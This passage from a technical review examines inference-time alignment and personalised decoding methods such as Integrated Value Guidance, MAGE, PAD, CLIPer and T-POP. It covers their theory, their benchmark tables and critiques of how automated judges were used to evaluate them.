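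Kang measures this with the matrix $G = \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{w}_i \mathbf{w}_i^\top]$, averaged over users. The mean squared change in users' rewards from an error $\mathbf{g}$ in the features is $\mathbf{g}^\top G\, \mathbf{g}$. If $G$ has full rank, which requires at least as many users as features, every error affects someone's reward. For the two readers in the earlier example, the eigenvalues of $G$ are 0.5 and 0.18. For two identical readers who favour warmth, they are 0.68 and 0, and the zero eigenvalue corresponds to the hidden error. Kang's actual condition is weaker than full rank. An error needs to affect someone's reward only if it would change which response is best for some user.

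Under this condition, a system that always acts on its current best estimate loses a limited total amount of reward, however long it runs. The loss in each round is the difference in reward between the user's true favourite and the response the system ranks first. If the condition fails, the theorem implies that the total loss of any learner in a broad class grows at least logarithmically with the number of interactions. In a simulation with 10 users and 10 features, most of the losses came at the start, and they nearly stopped after that.

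The proofs assume that the true reward lies within a compact class of models and that each user's best response beats all others by a fixed margin. The second assumption is doubtful for text, because two responses may differ only by a comma and have nearly the same reward.

These assumptions also guarantee that the diversity condition holds. If it failed, there would be pairs of models that become ever harder to distinguish using users' choices, yet keep recommending different responses with a fixed loss of reward. In a compact class, such pairs would have a limit where both models give each user the same rewards, so the loss would be zero, which contradicts the fixed loss. The logarithmic lower bound therefore describes a case that cannot arise under the stated assumptions, and Kang's corresponding result for stored data doesn't list diversity as an assumption.

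Diversity in users' tastes can still affect how long the early, high-loss phase lasts. The bound on total loss depends on how much worse a harmful model predicts users' choices than the true model does. Halving that difference at least quadruples the bound's main term, and the difference can be very small when users have similar tastes.

The theorem covers only users who are already in the data. Because of the hidden error, a system trained on readers who value warmth could misjudge a reply by 0.30 for the first new user who values brevity. Asking that user more questions would not correct the error, because a questionnaire like PReF's adjusts only the weights, not the features.

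## Experiments on general preferences: combining implicit and explicit guidance

A decoder can use both kinds of value function in the same response. Implicit value functions, which cover the whole vocabulary at once, suit constant small adjustments. Explicit value functions are usually more practical when consulted only now and then. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Language Model Alignment via Integrated Value Guidance*, divide the work this way and also tried each kind in the other's role.

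Their experiments use general preferences, not those of any individual, for positive film reviews, good summaries, and answers that GPT-4 Turbo evaluates favourably. The experiments measure how much each form of guidance raises a given score, and a decoder that can't raise a shared score is unlikely to raise a personal one.

### The algorithm

Integrated Value Guidance (IVG) has three settings: the number of drafts it keeps ($W$), the number of continuations it writes for each draft ($K$), and the length of each continuation in tokens ($L$). It starts with $W$ empty drafts and repeats three steps:

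1. The base model writes $K$ continuations of $L$ tokens for each draft. It draws every token by the rule of emulated fine-tuning, which adds a multiple of the implicit log-ratio to the base model's log-probability.
2. The explicit value function scores all $WK$ extended drafts.
3. The decoder keeps the $W$ drafts with the highest scores and drops the rest.

When every remaining draft is complete, the decoder returns the one with the highest score.

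Suppose $W = K = 2$, and the first round produces four openings for the panicking presenter. "That sounds really stressful" scores 0.8, "That is a common fear" 0.6, "Practice once more tonight" 0.5 and "You'll be fine" 0.4. The search keeps the first two, and the base model writes two continuations of each. If both continuations of "That sounds really stressful" then score highest, every later draft will begin with those words.

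Two earlier methods are special cases. Emulated fine-tuning uses only the first step, producing one draft without ranking. *Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) leaves the base model's token probabilities unchanged and ranks the drafts by their implicit value. Its small models only read finished chunks of text, so they don't need to share the base model's vocabulary, and the method works even with a commercial model that returns text but no probabilities. The drafts can also be ranked with an ordinary reward model, a version that *From Outcomes to Processes* (2025) uses as a baseline.

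With one draft and chunks as long as the whole response, chunk-level search becomes best-of-N sampling. Shorter chunks give the decoder more choices, so its output can drift further from the base model. Picking one of $K$ sampled chunks makes any chunk at most $K$ times as likely as before, so with a single draft each choice adds at most $\log K$ to the KL divergence. For $K = 4$ and a response of 200 tokens, the total divergence is at most 1.4 for best-of-4, 9.7 for chunks of 30 tokens and 55 for chunks of 5. IVG's token-wise adjustments can add to this drift.

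### Tests with a known reward

In the first set of experiments, the smallest GPT-2 model, with 124 million parameters, supplied both value functions. Larger GPT-2 models, with up to 1.5 billion parameters, generated the text. The tasks were continuing film reviews in a positive tone and summarising Reddit posts.

For each task, Liu, Zhou and colleagues used a "gold" reward model in place of human judges. It labelled pairs of responses by sampling each preference from Bradley–Terry probabilities, and the small models learned from these labels. The gold model then scored the guided text on 1,000 test prompts.

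This design is strong because it uses different scores for guidance and evaluation, whereas the main test of ARGS used the same score for both. A decoder that exploits errors in its guide will raise the guide's score without raising the gold reward. The prompts, base models and guides were the same throughout, so differences in gold reward beyond sampling noise come from the decoding method. It is less certain how much these differences would matter to people, because the gold model for summaries was only 73.6% accurate on held-out human comparisons.

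These are the average gold rewards for GPT-2 XL, the largest base model, with four drafts, four continuations each and chunks of 5 tokens:

| Token-wise guidance | Chunk ranking | Film reviews | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1.67 | −0.89 |
| Implicit | None | 4.47 | −0.60 |
| Explicit | None | 2.57 | −0.84 |
| None | Implicit | 4.54 | 0.53 |
| None | Explicit | 4.84 | 1.48 |
| Implicit | Implicit | 5.25 | 0.23 |
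| Explicit | Implicit | 4.78 | 0.51 |
| Explicit | Explicit | 4.81 | 1.46 |
| Implicit | Explicit (IVG) | 5.41 | 1.57 |

On film reviews, implicit token-wise guidance achieved most of the possible improvement without any ranking. The smaller GPT-2 medium improved by a similar amount, from 1.80 to 4.48. The gold reward is a classifier's log-odds that the review is positive. An average of 1.67 corresponds to a probability of about 84%, 4.47 to 98.9% and 5.41 to 99.6%, so a method that has reached 4.5 has little left to gain.

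On summaries, token-wise guidance of either kind barely helped, and nearly all the improvement came from ranking chunks. Zhou, Liu and colleagues had seen a similar contrast with weak-to-strong search. They suggest that replacing "hate" with "love" is enough to change the tone of a review, whereas a good summary depends on longer stretches of text.

In tests with a budget of 16 continuations per round, film reviews did best with one draft and 16 continuations, while summaries did best with eight drafts and two continuations each. Short chunks suited reviews, and medium-length ones suited summaries.

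Using implicit values for both sampling and ranking made summaries worse than using them for ranking alone, at all three base model sizes. A derivation in *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) helps explain this. Sampling tokens according to the log-ratio should raise the text's implicit reward, but that reward is only an estimate of the gold one. A decoder that uses the same estimate for sampling and ranking can favour text that the estimate overrates at both steps. An explicit value function probably makes different errors, so it can reject some of that text.

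IVG scored highest on both tasks, but on summaries it beat explicit ranking alone by only 0.06 to 0.26, depending on the base model. Part of the lead could come from selection, because IVG's score is the best of four guidance strengths, as judged by the gold reward, while explicit ranking alone had no strength to adjust.

### Tests with GPT-4 Turbo as judge

The second set of experiments used the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval 2.0, the version of the benchmark that corrects for response length. GPT-4 Turbo compared each response with one it had written itself. The base models were the chat models Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 70B, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B.

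The experiments used two sources of guidance. "Tulu guidance" took implicit values from Tulu 2 7B, an open model built on Llama 2, before and after DPO tuning. Its explicit value function came from a Llama 3 reward model and UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses rated by GPT-4. "Ultra guidance" derived both value functions from Llama 2 7B and UltraFeedback, so it compares implicit and explicit guidance more fairly.

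Liu, Zhou and colleagues kept two drafts, wrote two continuations of each, and used chunks of 30 tokens. The length-controlled win rates, in per cent, were:

| Base model | Guidance | None | Implicit, token-wise | Best-of-4, explicit | Implicit chunk search | Explicit chunk search | IVG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Tulu | 10.04 | 10.09 | 12.00 | 11.96 | 13.76 | 16.46 |
| Llama 2 70B | Tulu | 16.93 | 16.07 | 18.70 | 18.57 | 19.32 | 20.72 |
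| Mistral 7B | Tulu | 19.51 | 19.62 | 22.10 | 22.77 | 27.50 | 26.51 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Tulu | 25.58 | 25.32 | 28.71 | 28.62 | 32.49 | 33.75 |
| Llama 2 7B | Ultra | 10.04 | 11.53 | 12.51 | 12.36 | 13.31 | 15.92 |
| Llama 2 70B | Ultra | 16.93 | 17.85 | 18.58 | 18.20 | 19.82 | 21.69 |
| Mistral 7B | Ultra | 19.51 | 19.64 | 24.04 | 22.78 | 26.78 | 26.46 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Ultra | 25.58 | 25.11 | 29.29 | 28.76 | 31.57 | 29.99 |

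In the two results the abstract highlights, IVG raised Mistral 7B's win rate from 19.51% to 26.51% and Mixtral's from 25.58% to 33.75%. But explicit chunk-level search alone raised Mistral's to 27.50%. IVG beat explicit search in five of the eight pairs and lost in three. On average, explicit search added 5.1 percentage points to the unguided win rate and IVG added 5.9, so most of IVG's gain came from explicit search.

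Implicit token-wise guidance by itself changed the win rate by an average of only 0.1 points and lowered it in three pairs, whereas the same technique nearly solved the film review task. General helpfulness may depend less on individual word choice. The guides were also weaker relative to the task, since a 7B model had to improve on the answers of chat models up to ten times its size.

Combining the two kinds of guidance (IVG) beat explicit search in all four Llama 2 pairs, by an average of 2.1 points, but in only one of the four pairs with Mistral or Mixtral. Both implicit guides descend from Llama 2, and log-ratios may transfer better within a model family. The Llama models also started with the lowest win rates, so they had the most room to improve. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

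The tables have no error bars. If each prompt were an independent win or loss, a win rate of 26.5% on 805 prompts would have a standard error of about 1.6 points. IVG's seven-point gain for Mistral is much larger than that, but most of the differences between IVG and explicit search are not. The agreement among the four Llama pairs is better evidence than any single difference.

Without the length correction, IVG beat explicit search in seven of the eight pairs, and its average lead was 1.6 points instead of 0.9. Removing the correction reversed the order for Mistral under Tulu guidance, with IVG winning 25.15% of comparisons and explicit search 24.21%. Part of the gain from implicit guidance therefore probably came from longer responses, which would be a drawback for a reader who likes short answers.

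Explicit token-wise guidance failed on some models. Unguided Mistral responses averaged 2.05 on UltraRM, a separate reward model. Explicitly guiding every token lowered this to −8.01 with the Tulu value function and −0.85 with the Ultra one. Mixtral's score fell from 1.89 to −3.58 with the Tulu function but only to 1.74 with the Ultra one, and the Llama models' scores hardly changed. Liu, Zhou and colleagues had chosen the guidance strength on Llama 2 7B and kept it for the other models, so the low scores may be due more to an unsuitable strength than to a flaw in explicit values.

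### Why tokens and chunks might need different value functions

Liu, Zhou and colleagues conclude that implicit values work better for tokens and explicit values for chunks, but acknowledge that they have no theory to explain this. The difference in ranking ability looks real, because explicit search beat implicit search in all eight AlpacaEval pairs, including the four under Ultra guidance, where both value functions had the same starting model and data.

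*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) offers one possible reason. The researchers trained implicit and explicit reward models from the same six language models, with the same data and loss, and tested how well each ranked complete responses. The implicit models generally did worse than the explicit ones on paraphrased or translated responses, but did as well or better on mathematics and code, which were absent from the training data.

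They analysed training and attribute the difference to how each model computes its score. An explicit model scores a response from its internal representation of the text, so raising the score of one response tends to raise the scores of others with similar representations. An implicit model adds up the log-ratios of particular tokens, so training it to prefer "That sounds really stressful" may leave the score of "What a nerve-racking day ahead" unchanged, or even lower it.

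Sensitivity to exact wording should matter less when choosing the next word than when comparing two 30-token passages that make the same point in different words. This would fit the IVG results, but Razin and colleagues did not test decoding or partial responses.

They did rule out another explanation, that implicit models rank responses poorly because they have to learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. They tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. These routes are hard to find but easy to check. The implicit models could not write a single correct route, but they identified the correct one in 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for the explicit models.

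A model can evidently judge text it couldn't produce, so it is less surprising that weak models can guide strong ones. In weak-to-strong search, Zephyr, a 7B model that won only about 10% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo, helped raise the length-controlled win rate of Llama 3 70B from 34.4% to 37.9%. It also helped raise GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct's win rate from 16.0% to 20.1%, using chunks of 100 tokens.

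The way errors accumulate could produce the same pattern. Suppose one token typically changes the expected reward by 0.05, and the changes are uncorrelated. Over 30 tokens the typical change is then $0.05\sqrt{30} \approx 0.27$. An explicit value function estimates the total directly, so its error need not grow with the length of the chunk. If that error is about 0.2, it is four times the typical effect of a single token but smaller than that of a 30-token chunk.

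An implicit value function estimates the change in value at each token separately. If each estimate is off by 0.04, the function is accurate enough to be useful for single tokens. Over a chunk, independent errors add up to 0.22, slightly more than the explicit function's error. But if the implicit function overrates enthusiastic words, an enthusiastic chunk may gain 0.04 at almost every token, for a total error near 1.2, and the ranking of chunks would mostly measure enthusiasm.

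The numbers are invented. The argument depends on the explicit function's errors being largely unrelated between similar prefixes, because errors shared by all candidates cancel out. Measuring both functions' errors at several chunk lengths would test this idea.

It also suggests why the best chunk length varies. Longer chunks differ more in value and are easier to rank, but they leave fewer opportunities to choose. The task matters too, because a mistake in a proof may take pages to become apparent, whereas an unsuitable tone is obvious within a sentence. *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) tested an explicit value function on competition mathematics with chunks of 16 to 16,384 tokens, and found that 4,096 tokens worked best, over a hundred times the length used in IVG.

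Token-wise explicit guidance can sometimes work well, though. In a pilot experiment, Liu, Li and colleagues found that adjusting the probabilities of whole blocks was as effective as adjusting those of single tokens. They preferred blocks because adjusting them was faster.

### A later comparison with preference weights

In *Merge and Guide*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of guidance in a setting closer to personalisation. Their system, MAGE, takes preference weights on two qualities and adjusts its output to match. The implicit and explicit value functions both act on every token, and the explicit one has a separate output for each token in the vocabulary. In the tests described here, the base models and guides were all versions of Llama 2 7B.

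For about ten settings of the weights, they calculated the average reward on each quality and plotted the results as points. They then measured the hypervolume, which for two qualities is the total area covered by rectangles drawn from a fixed reference point to each result. A larger area means better compromises or a wider range of them. The three pairs of qualities gave these hypervolumes:

| Guidance | Helpful and humorous | Helpful and harmless | Faithful and preferred summaries |
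|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.46 | 6.87 | 2.56 |
| Implicit | 9.65 | 7.12 | 2.64 |
| Explicit | 10.95 | 7.18 | 2.58 |

Explicit guidance clearly outperformed implicit guidance only where humour was involved. The two were almost level on helpfulness and harmlessness, and implicit guidance was slightly ahead on summaries. The table has no error bars, so the small differences may be due to chance.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap on humour to the tuned model used to compute the implicit values. PPO training for humour was unstable and stopped early because it repeatedly exceeded its limit on KL divergence. The log-ratio between a half-trained model and its reference gives noisy guidance. They trained the explicit value function by regression on the final reward, which does not depend on successful PPO training.

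*Se-DPO* (2026) offers some support for this from a different tuning method. It tracked the implicit reward of individual tokens during DPO training. The ranking of tokens moved closer to the final ranking over time, but the 20% of tokens with the largest rewards kept changing. A model whose training stopped early could therefore apply its strongest guidance to the wrong tokens.

Explicit value functions can train badly too. In MAGE, the value function for faithfulness took much longer to settle than the others, and its accuracy fluctuated more. Faithfulness is one of the two qualities in the summary test, where explicit guidance added only 0.02 to the hypervolume. In each of the three tests, the better kind of guidance may have been the one whose training went better.

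MAGE also shows that explicit values can guide single tokens successfully, despite the collapse on Mistral. Xie, Zhang and colleagues used separate validation data to choose the guidance strength for each task, and their value function was as large as the base model and came from the same family. Either difference could explain the better result.

They also tried a way of applying preference weights that needs less computation. They used the weights to average the parameters of the value functions, then ran the single resulting model instead of running one value function per quality and adding the outputs. In the experiment with humour, this lowered the hypervolume for explicit guidance from 10.95 to 10.09 but hardly affected implicit guidance, which scored 9.61. Implicit and explicit guidance were again level on helpfulness and harmlessness, at 7.04 and 7.02, while on summaries implicit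 guidance scored 2.68 and explicit guidance 2.50. Most of these changes are small, so averaging seems a reasonable substitute for separate value functions, at least when they all started from the same model.

MAGE tunes several models on different mixtures of the rewards, whereas IVG keeps the base model fixed. It then combines the tuned models' parameters for each set of preference weights. If one model was tuned on a 70:30 mixture of two rewards and another on a 30:70 mixture, a person with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 gets a model whose parameters are 1.5 times those of the first minus 0.5 times those of the second.

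Xie, Zhang and colleagues argue that this is necessary because no single base model suits every preference. When they guided three fixed models on the summary task, the results stayed within a small region at every guidance strength, while the rebuilt models covered a much wider range. If that held generally, it would be a serious objection to serving everyone from one base model. But the fixed models were tested with explicit guidance on the faithfulness and preference task, where it added almost nothing even to the rebuilt models. A better guide might have moved the fixed models much further.

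## Experiments with simulated users and automated judges

IVG raises a score that everyone shares, which is a different task from giving different people different replies. Most researchers who study personalised replies use simulated users and automated judges instead of people. A simulated user may be just one instruction, such as "Your answer should be concise as much as possible". This makes thousands of comparisons practical, but a method can then score well even if no reader would agree with the judge.

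Four of the methods described earlier have results of this kind:

| Method | Simulated preferences | Base models | Judges | Compared with preference prompting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAS | Length, formality, three qualities of summaries | Llama 7B models | Word counts, reward models | No |
| PAD | Helpful, harmless, humorous, and eight other combinations | Llama 3 8B and four others | Reward models, GPT-4 | Yes |
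| CLIPer | Elementary or PhD level, concise or verbose, playful or harsh | Tulu 7B | Reward model, GPT-4o-mini, six students | Yes |
| T-POP | Creative, verbose, concise, uplifting | Mistral 7B, Qwen2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B | ArmoRM, GPT-4o | Yes |

ArmoRM is a reward model with separate outputs for several qualities. Amulet appears below as a baseline in the T-POP experiments.

### Adjusting length and mixing rewards

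Han and colleagues had Llama 2 7B write one-paragraph explanations of topics such as data compression. They trained one value function to favour short text and then varied the guidance strength, a single number set while the model is running. The average number of words fell steadily as the strength rose. This result is hard to dispute because counting words requires no judge.

The evidence on formality consists only of examples. The paragraph on data compression opened with a self-described "lame dad joke" at one end of the range and read like a textbook at the other. Han and colleagues argue that guidance complements prompting because finding a prompt that produces exactly the right degree of a quality takes time. They did not test the obvious alternative, an instruction such as "use about 60 words".

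They also combined their three value functions for summaries by adding the outputs with equal weights. This raised all three rewards and did better than two forms of PPO. The first tuned a single model on the sum of the rewards, but during training the model swung between favouring different rewards and then collapsed onto one. The second, Rewarded Soup, averaged the parameters of three separately tuned models. The scores came from the same reward models used to train the value functions. They tried only equal weights, so the experiment didn't test whether the method can serve people who weigh the three qualities differently.

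### Guidance against a sentence in the prompt

For PAD, Chen and colleagues used two sets of prompts, one from the Personalized Soups project and one from a dataset called HelpSteer2. GPT-4 compared each method's replies with those of the unguided Llama 3 8B. With one preference at a time, PAD won 84% and 80% of these comparisons, and preference prompting won 78% and 75%. The win rates for each quality, in per cent, were:

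| Prompts | Preferences at once | Method | Helpful | Harmless | Humorous | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized Soups | One | Prompting | 70 | 90 | 74 | 78 |
| Personalized Soups | One | PAD | 74 | 92 | 88 | 84 |
| Personalized Soups | Three | Prompting | 70 | 87 | 71 | 76 |
| Personalized Soups | Three | PAD | 63 | 87 | 83 | 78 |
| HelpSteer2 | One | Prompting | 56 | 82 | 86 | 75 |
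| HelpSteer2 | One | PAD | 62 | 87 | 92 | 80 |
| HelpSteer2 | Three | Prompting | 51 | 82 | 47 | 60 |
| HelpSteer2 | Three | PAD | 43 | 77 | 88 | 69 |

PAD led on every quality when replies had to show only one. When each reply had to be helpful, harmless and humorous, its overall lead came entirely from humour. It was 7 or 8 points behind prompting on helpfulness, and on HelpSteer2 it won only 43% of the helpfulness comparisons with the unguided model. On the first set of prompts, its closest competitor was Personalized Soups rather than prompting, at 81%. Personalized Soups tunes a model for each preference and merges the models' parameters.

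Humour also showed the clearest advantage of guiding each token over choosing among finished replies. Unguided replies averaged −0.92 on a humour reward model. Picking the best of 10 replies raised the average only to −0.78, while guiding each token raised it to 0.82. This is possibly because the base model rarely jokes, so ten replies may not include a funny one.

Chen and colleagues then tested PAD on preferences that were absent from training, using all eight combinations of expert or preliminary, informative or concise, and creative or factual. PAD had a higher win rate than prompting in every combination. However, some of these preferences were similar to attributes in the training data, which included labels for complexity and verbosity.

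All the replies stopped at 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, and the T-POP experiments had the same limit. A simulated user who wanted an informative or verbose reply therefore never received a long one. Errors that build up over hundreds of tokens were also unlikely to appear.

Stronger guidance improved results only up to a point. PAD's scores for helpfulness and harmlessness then fell, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the text moving too far from the base model's knowledge. T-POP's reward likewise peaked when the weight on the learned reward was 1 and was lower at 2 and 5.

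For CLIPer, Su and colleagues compared guidance and prompting directly, not through a shared opponent. CLIPer's win rates, averaged over two sets of prompts and two automated judges, were:

| Opponent | One preference | Two preferences | Three preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided model | 83.4% | 72.5% | 82.7% |
| Preference prompting | 53.0% | 50.5% | 53.2% |
| Tuned or merged models | 58.0% | 57.3% | 68.4% |

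The large gain over the unguided model almost disappears against a model given the preference in its prompt. The rounding of the published rates suggests 50 prompts per preference in each set, which would give the 53.0% a standard error of about two points, so the result could easily be a tie. A classifier with a billion parameters was no more accurate than the one with 160 million, so a larger classifier of the same kind would probably not have changed this.

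The comparison also looks odd because, on the prompts used for tuning, the average win rate against prompting stayed between 49% and 55% as the guidance strength rose from 0.05 to 1. At 0.05, a token with a classifier probability of 0.9 gains only 12% in odds over one with a probability of 0.1, so the text should be almost unguided and lose badly to prompting. Yet at this strength CLIPer also beat the tuned models in about 76% of comparisons on one set of prompts, as scored by the reward model.

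The paper describes the base model as receiving only the question, but the results make more sense if its prompt also included the preference. In that case, the experiment compared prompting alone with prompting plus guidance, and guidance added very little.

CLIPer did better in a small human test. Six PhD students each read 50 pairs of replies, one guided and one prompted, and chose the reply that better fitted "elementary level, playful and concise". They chose the guided reply 65.3% of the time. (The published counts for one student add up to 60, apparently because of a misprint, but the percentages are consistent with 50.) Two students chose the guided reply 86% and 90% of the time, and the other four averaged 54%. One student agreed with the majority on only half of the questions. The students were applying criteria they were given, so the test doesn't show which replies they would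 have liked for themselves.

In the T-POP experiments, Qu and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the results as well as play the user for 100 rounds. These are the win rates over the unguided model, averaged over three base models and three sets of prompts:

| Preference | Prompting | Amulet | T-POP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative | 93.9% | 94.2% | 98.6% |
| Verbose | 86.6% | 85.5% | 94.3% |
| Concise | 87.9% | 84.6% | 87.7% |
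| Uplifting | 86.0% | 93.6% | 96.2% |
| Average | 88.6% | 89.5% | 94.2% |

T-POP did best overall, but after 100 choices it was no better at being concise than a model with one extra sentence in its prompt.

Win rates over a shared opponent are hard to compare with CLIPer's, which were measured directly against prompting, but the Bradley–Terry formula gives a rough conversion. PAD's 84% and prompting's 78% imply that PAD would win about 60% of direct comparisons, and the figures for HelpSteer2 imply 57%. By the same arithmetic, T-POP would beat prompting 68% of the time and Amulet 52%, while CLIPer's measured rates were 50% to 53%. So when a preference fits into a sentence, guided decoding seems to range from no better than prompting to moderately better. Nearly all of this evidence comes from base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Today's larger models follow instructions more reliably,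 so guidance would probably improve their responses less.

Guidance and prompting can also reinforce each other. Han and colleagues had GPT-3.5 search for homes through a programming interface, a task with a clear criterion of success. Guidance raised the success rate from 17.4% to 27.9% when the prompt only described the interface, and from 62.8% to 84.5% when the prompt also contained a worked example. Guidance therefore added about twice as many percentage points with the better prompt. The task didn't involve personal preferences, but it is the cleanest test here of guidance and prompting together.

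### Preferences that nobody states

Su and colleagues accept that prompting is a strong baseline but argue that it works only for preferences people can state. Many people couldn't describe what they like in a reply, or wouldn't think to. For example, someone may skim long answers without ever asking for shorter ones.

The reply is reasonable, but the experiments with CLIPer and PAD can't support it because every preference in them was explicit. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that real preferences are often implicit in a person's requests and earlier conversations. T-POP comes closer because its decoder never receives the preference as input.

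It appears to learn quickly. In one test with Llama 3.1 8B and a user who wanted concise replies, the ArmoRM scores were:

| Method | Choices by the user | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided model | 0 | 0.39 |
| Preference prompting | 0 | 0.44 |
| T-POP | 5 | 0.56 |
| T-POP | 10 | 0.63 |
| T-POP, after convergence | up to 100 | 0.66 |
| Amulet | 0 | 0.67 |

T-POP overtook prompting after five choices. Amulet, which unlike T-POP is given the preference, did slightly better than T-POP's best result. The two were also almost level on mixed preferences such as "creative and concise", where Amulet averaged 0.556 and T-POP 0.559.

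A further test casts doubt on how much of T-POP's gain comes from the user. Qu and colleagues randomly reversed some of GPT-4o's 100 choices to imitate careless feedback. Reversing 37 lowered the score only from 0.656 to 0.649, which they take as a sign of robustness. With 49 reversed, the choices carried almost no information about what the user wanted, yet the score was still 0.610. An untrained reward model scored 0.451, so more than three quarters of the improvement remained. With 89 reversed, the system should have learned to avoid concise replies, but it still scored 0.493.

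Something other than the user's preference must have been raising the score. Training on any pairs of replies may have shifted the text towards features that ArmoRM happens to reward. Repeating the test with a user who wanted verbose replies would help settle this, since reversed choices should then produce shorter text.

The hidden preference in T-POP also fits into a short sentence, which is how the researchers gave it to GPT-4o. A simpler system could guess that sentence from a few choices and put it in the prompt, much as EXACT does with its attributes. None of these four studies included such a system for comparison, so they leave open whether an unstated preference needs guided decoding or whether guessing it and adding it to the prompt would be enough.

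### Judges that resemble the guide

CLIPer's results have the same weakness as the main test of ARGS, because one of the two automated judges was the reward model that had selected the classifier's training text. With that reward model as judge, CLIPer's win rates against models tuned for a single preference were 79% and 71% on the two sets of prompts. With GPT-4o-mini judging the same kind of comparison, they were 40% and 42%.

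The table's 58% average therefore hides a reversal. Su and colleagues explain that the tuned models had learned from GPT-4's preferences, which probably gave them an advantage with GPT-4o-mini. Neither judge was neutral, but the two agreed much better on the comparison with prompting, where all four single-preference win rates were between 50% and 55%.

Averages over preferences also hide differences between them. As scored by the reward model, CLIPer beat the tuned models in 74% to 96% of comparisons for five of the six preferences, but in only 26% to 28% for the sixth, a preference for harsh replies.

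PAD has a similar overlap between training and evaluation. Chen and colleagues scored most of its training pairs using the procedure from an earlier project, Rewards-in-Context, and evaluated the results with reward models that project had also used. On the Personalized Soups prompts, the related reward model's score for harmlessness rose from 0.83 to 1.03, while ArmoRM's score fell from 0.97 to 0.93.

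The reward model and GPT-4 also gave conflicting results for humour. Prompting for all three qualities lowered the humour reward from −0.93 to −1.28, which indicates less funny replies, but GPT-4 chose those replies in 71% of the humour comparisons. The criteria in the paper's sample judging prompt include helpfulness, creativity and level of detail, but not humour, so GPT-4 may partly have been favouring better replies in general. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the reward models sometimes contradict GPT-4.

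Qu and colleagues checked for this kind of bias by changing the judge:

| Judge | Prompting | Amulet | T-POP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.0% | 97.3% | 97.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73.4% | 97.6% | 98.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 81.4% | 91.2% | 90.9% |

T-POP's lead over prompting grew from almost nothing under GPT-4o to 25 and 10 points under the other judges. It should have shrunk if T-POP had merely learned to score well with GPT-4o. Amulet's lead over prompting also grew, and Amulet had no feedback from GPT-4o. This is the best evidence in these studies that changing the decoding can add to the effect of stating a preference in the prompt, though it comes from one experiment, apparently with one base model and one preference. The choice of judge also affected the comparison with prompting more than the choice between Amulet and T-POP did.

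Even a neutral judge's criteria can be too narrow. CLIPer and T-POP both instruct the judge to consider only the stated preference, and CLIPer explicitly excludes correctness and helpfulness. One of CLIPer's example prompts asks for the layers of the TCP/IP model, which describes how computers communicate over the internet, and one protocol for each layer. The reply written for an elementary school reader compares the model to a cake, lists the seven layers of a different model and names no protocols. It could still win on simplicity, even though it would not help a child who needed the answer for homework.

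### How well automated judges agree with people

Some recent studies report close agreement between automated judges and people. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026), nine graduate students read a user's profile and chose the more personalised and useful of two replies. Over 419 judgements, the automated judge matched the majority choice 90.1% of the time. Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.80. *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that operate a phone, reports 95.7% agreement and a κ of 0.89. Its judge checks listed criteria one at a time, which is easier than deciding whether a written reply suits someone.

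Other results for automated judges are much worse. *PersEvalBench* (2026) includes replies that do not properly use what is known about the user. People detected 94.4% of these errors, while the strongest automated judge detected 63.9%. In 26.6% of verdicts on these replies, the judges instead found the reply too personalised.

The most detailed comparison is Zhang, Liu and August's *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026). They took the attributes of real users from logged conversations and had five language models write two replies to each prompt, one generic and one using the attributes that people had marked as relevant. Three paid annotators rated each pair on a scale from 1 to 5, with 3 meaning no preference. They rated the personalised reply no better than the generic one in 54.6% of cases.

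The same five models then acted as judges:

| Judge | Average rating | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 3.18 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.02 | 0.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.43 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.52 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 3.49 | 0.18 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.41 | 0.11 |

All five judges overrated personalisation. Their correlations with the human ratings were low, but the annotators' ratings correlated with one another at only 0.325. If a fourth annotator had agreed with the others to the same extent, their ratings would have correlated with the average of the first three at about 0.44. The best judges were only a little worse than this, and the worst were close to useless. Training reward models on the human ratings didn't help much, since these models reached a correlation of only about 0.3.

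The inflated ratings matter most for comparisons with an unguided model. If judges favour any reply that looks personalised, they will raise the win rates of prompting, PAD and CLIPer. A comparison between guidance and prompting is less affected because both replies are personalised, which is another reason to give CLIPer's 53% more weight than its 83%.

Judges may also respond to superficial signs of personalisation. Some of the open models gave higher ratings to replies that mentioned an attribute outright, as in "Given your interest in machine learning", whereas the annotators were almost indifferent to such phrases. The models that used these phrases most when writing also rewarded them most when judging, with a correlation of 0.90 across the five models. *APM* (2026) produced the effect deliberately by telling a model to act as if it knew the user well, without giving it any information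 about the user. This raised the model's personalisation score by 369%, to 8.89 out of 10, when the judge had no user profile, but by only 12.5% when the judge had a list of attributes to compare the reply with.

Adding a second automated judge is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because judges can agree by making the same mistake. In another part of their study, Zhang, Liu and August asked people and models which of a user's attributes should affect the reply to a given prompt. Agreement (κ) was 0.60 among the models, 0.43 among the human annotators, and 0.30 between the models and the annotators. The models marked 40% to 60% of attributes as relevant, while people marked about 20%. The possibility of shared mistakes limits how much the DeepSeek and Qwen results can prove about T-POP.

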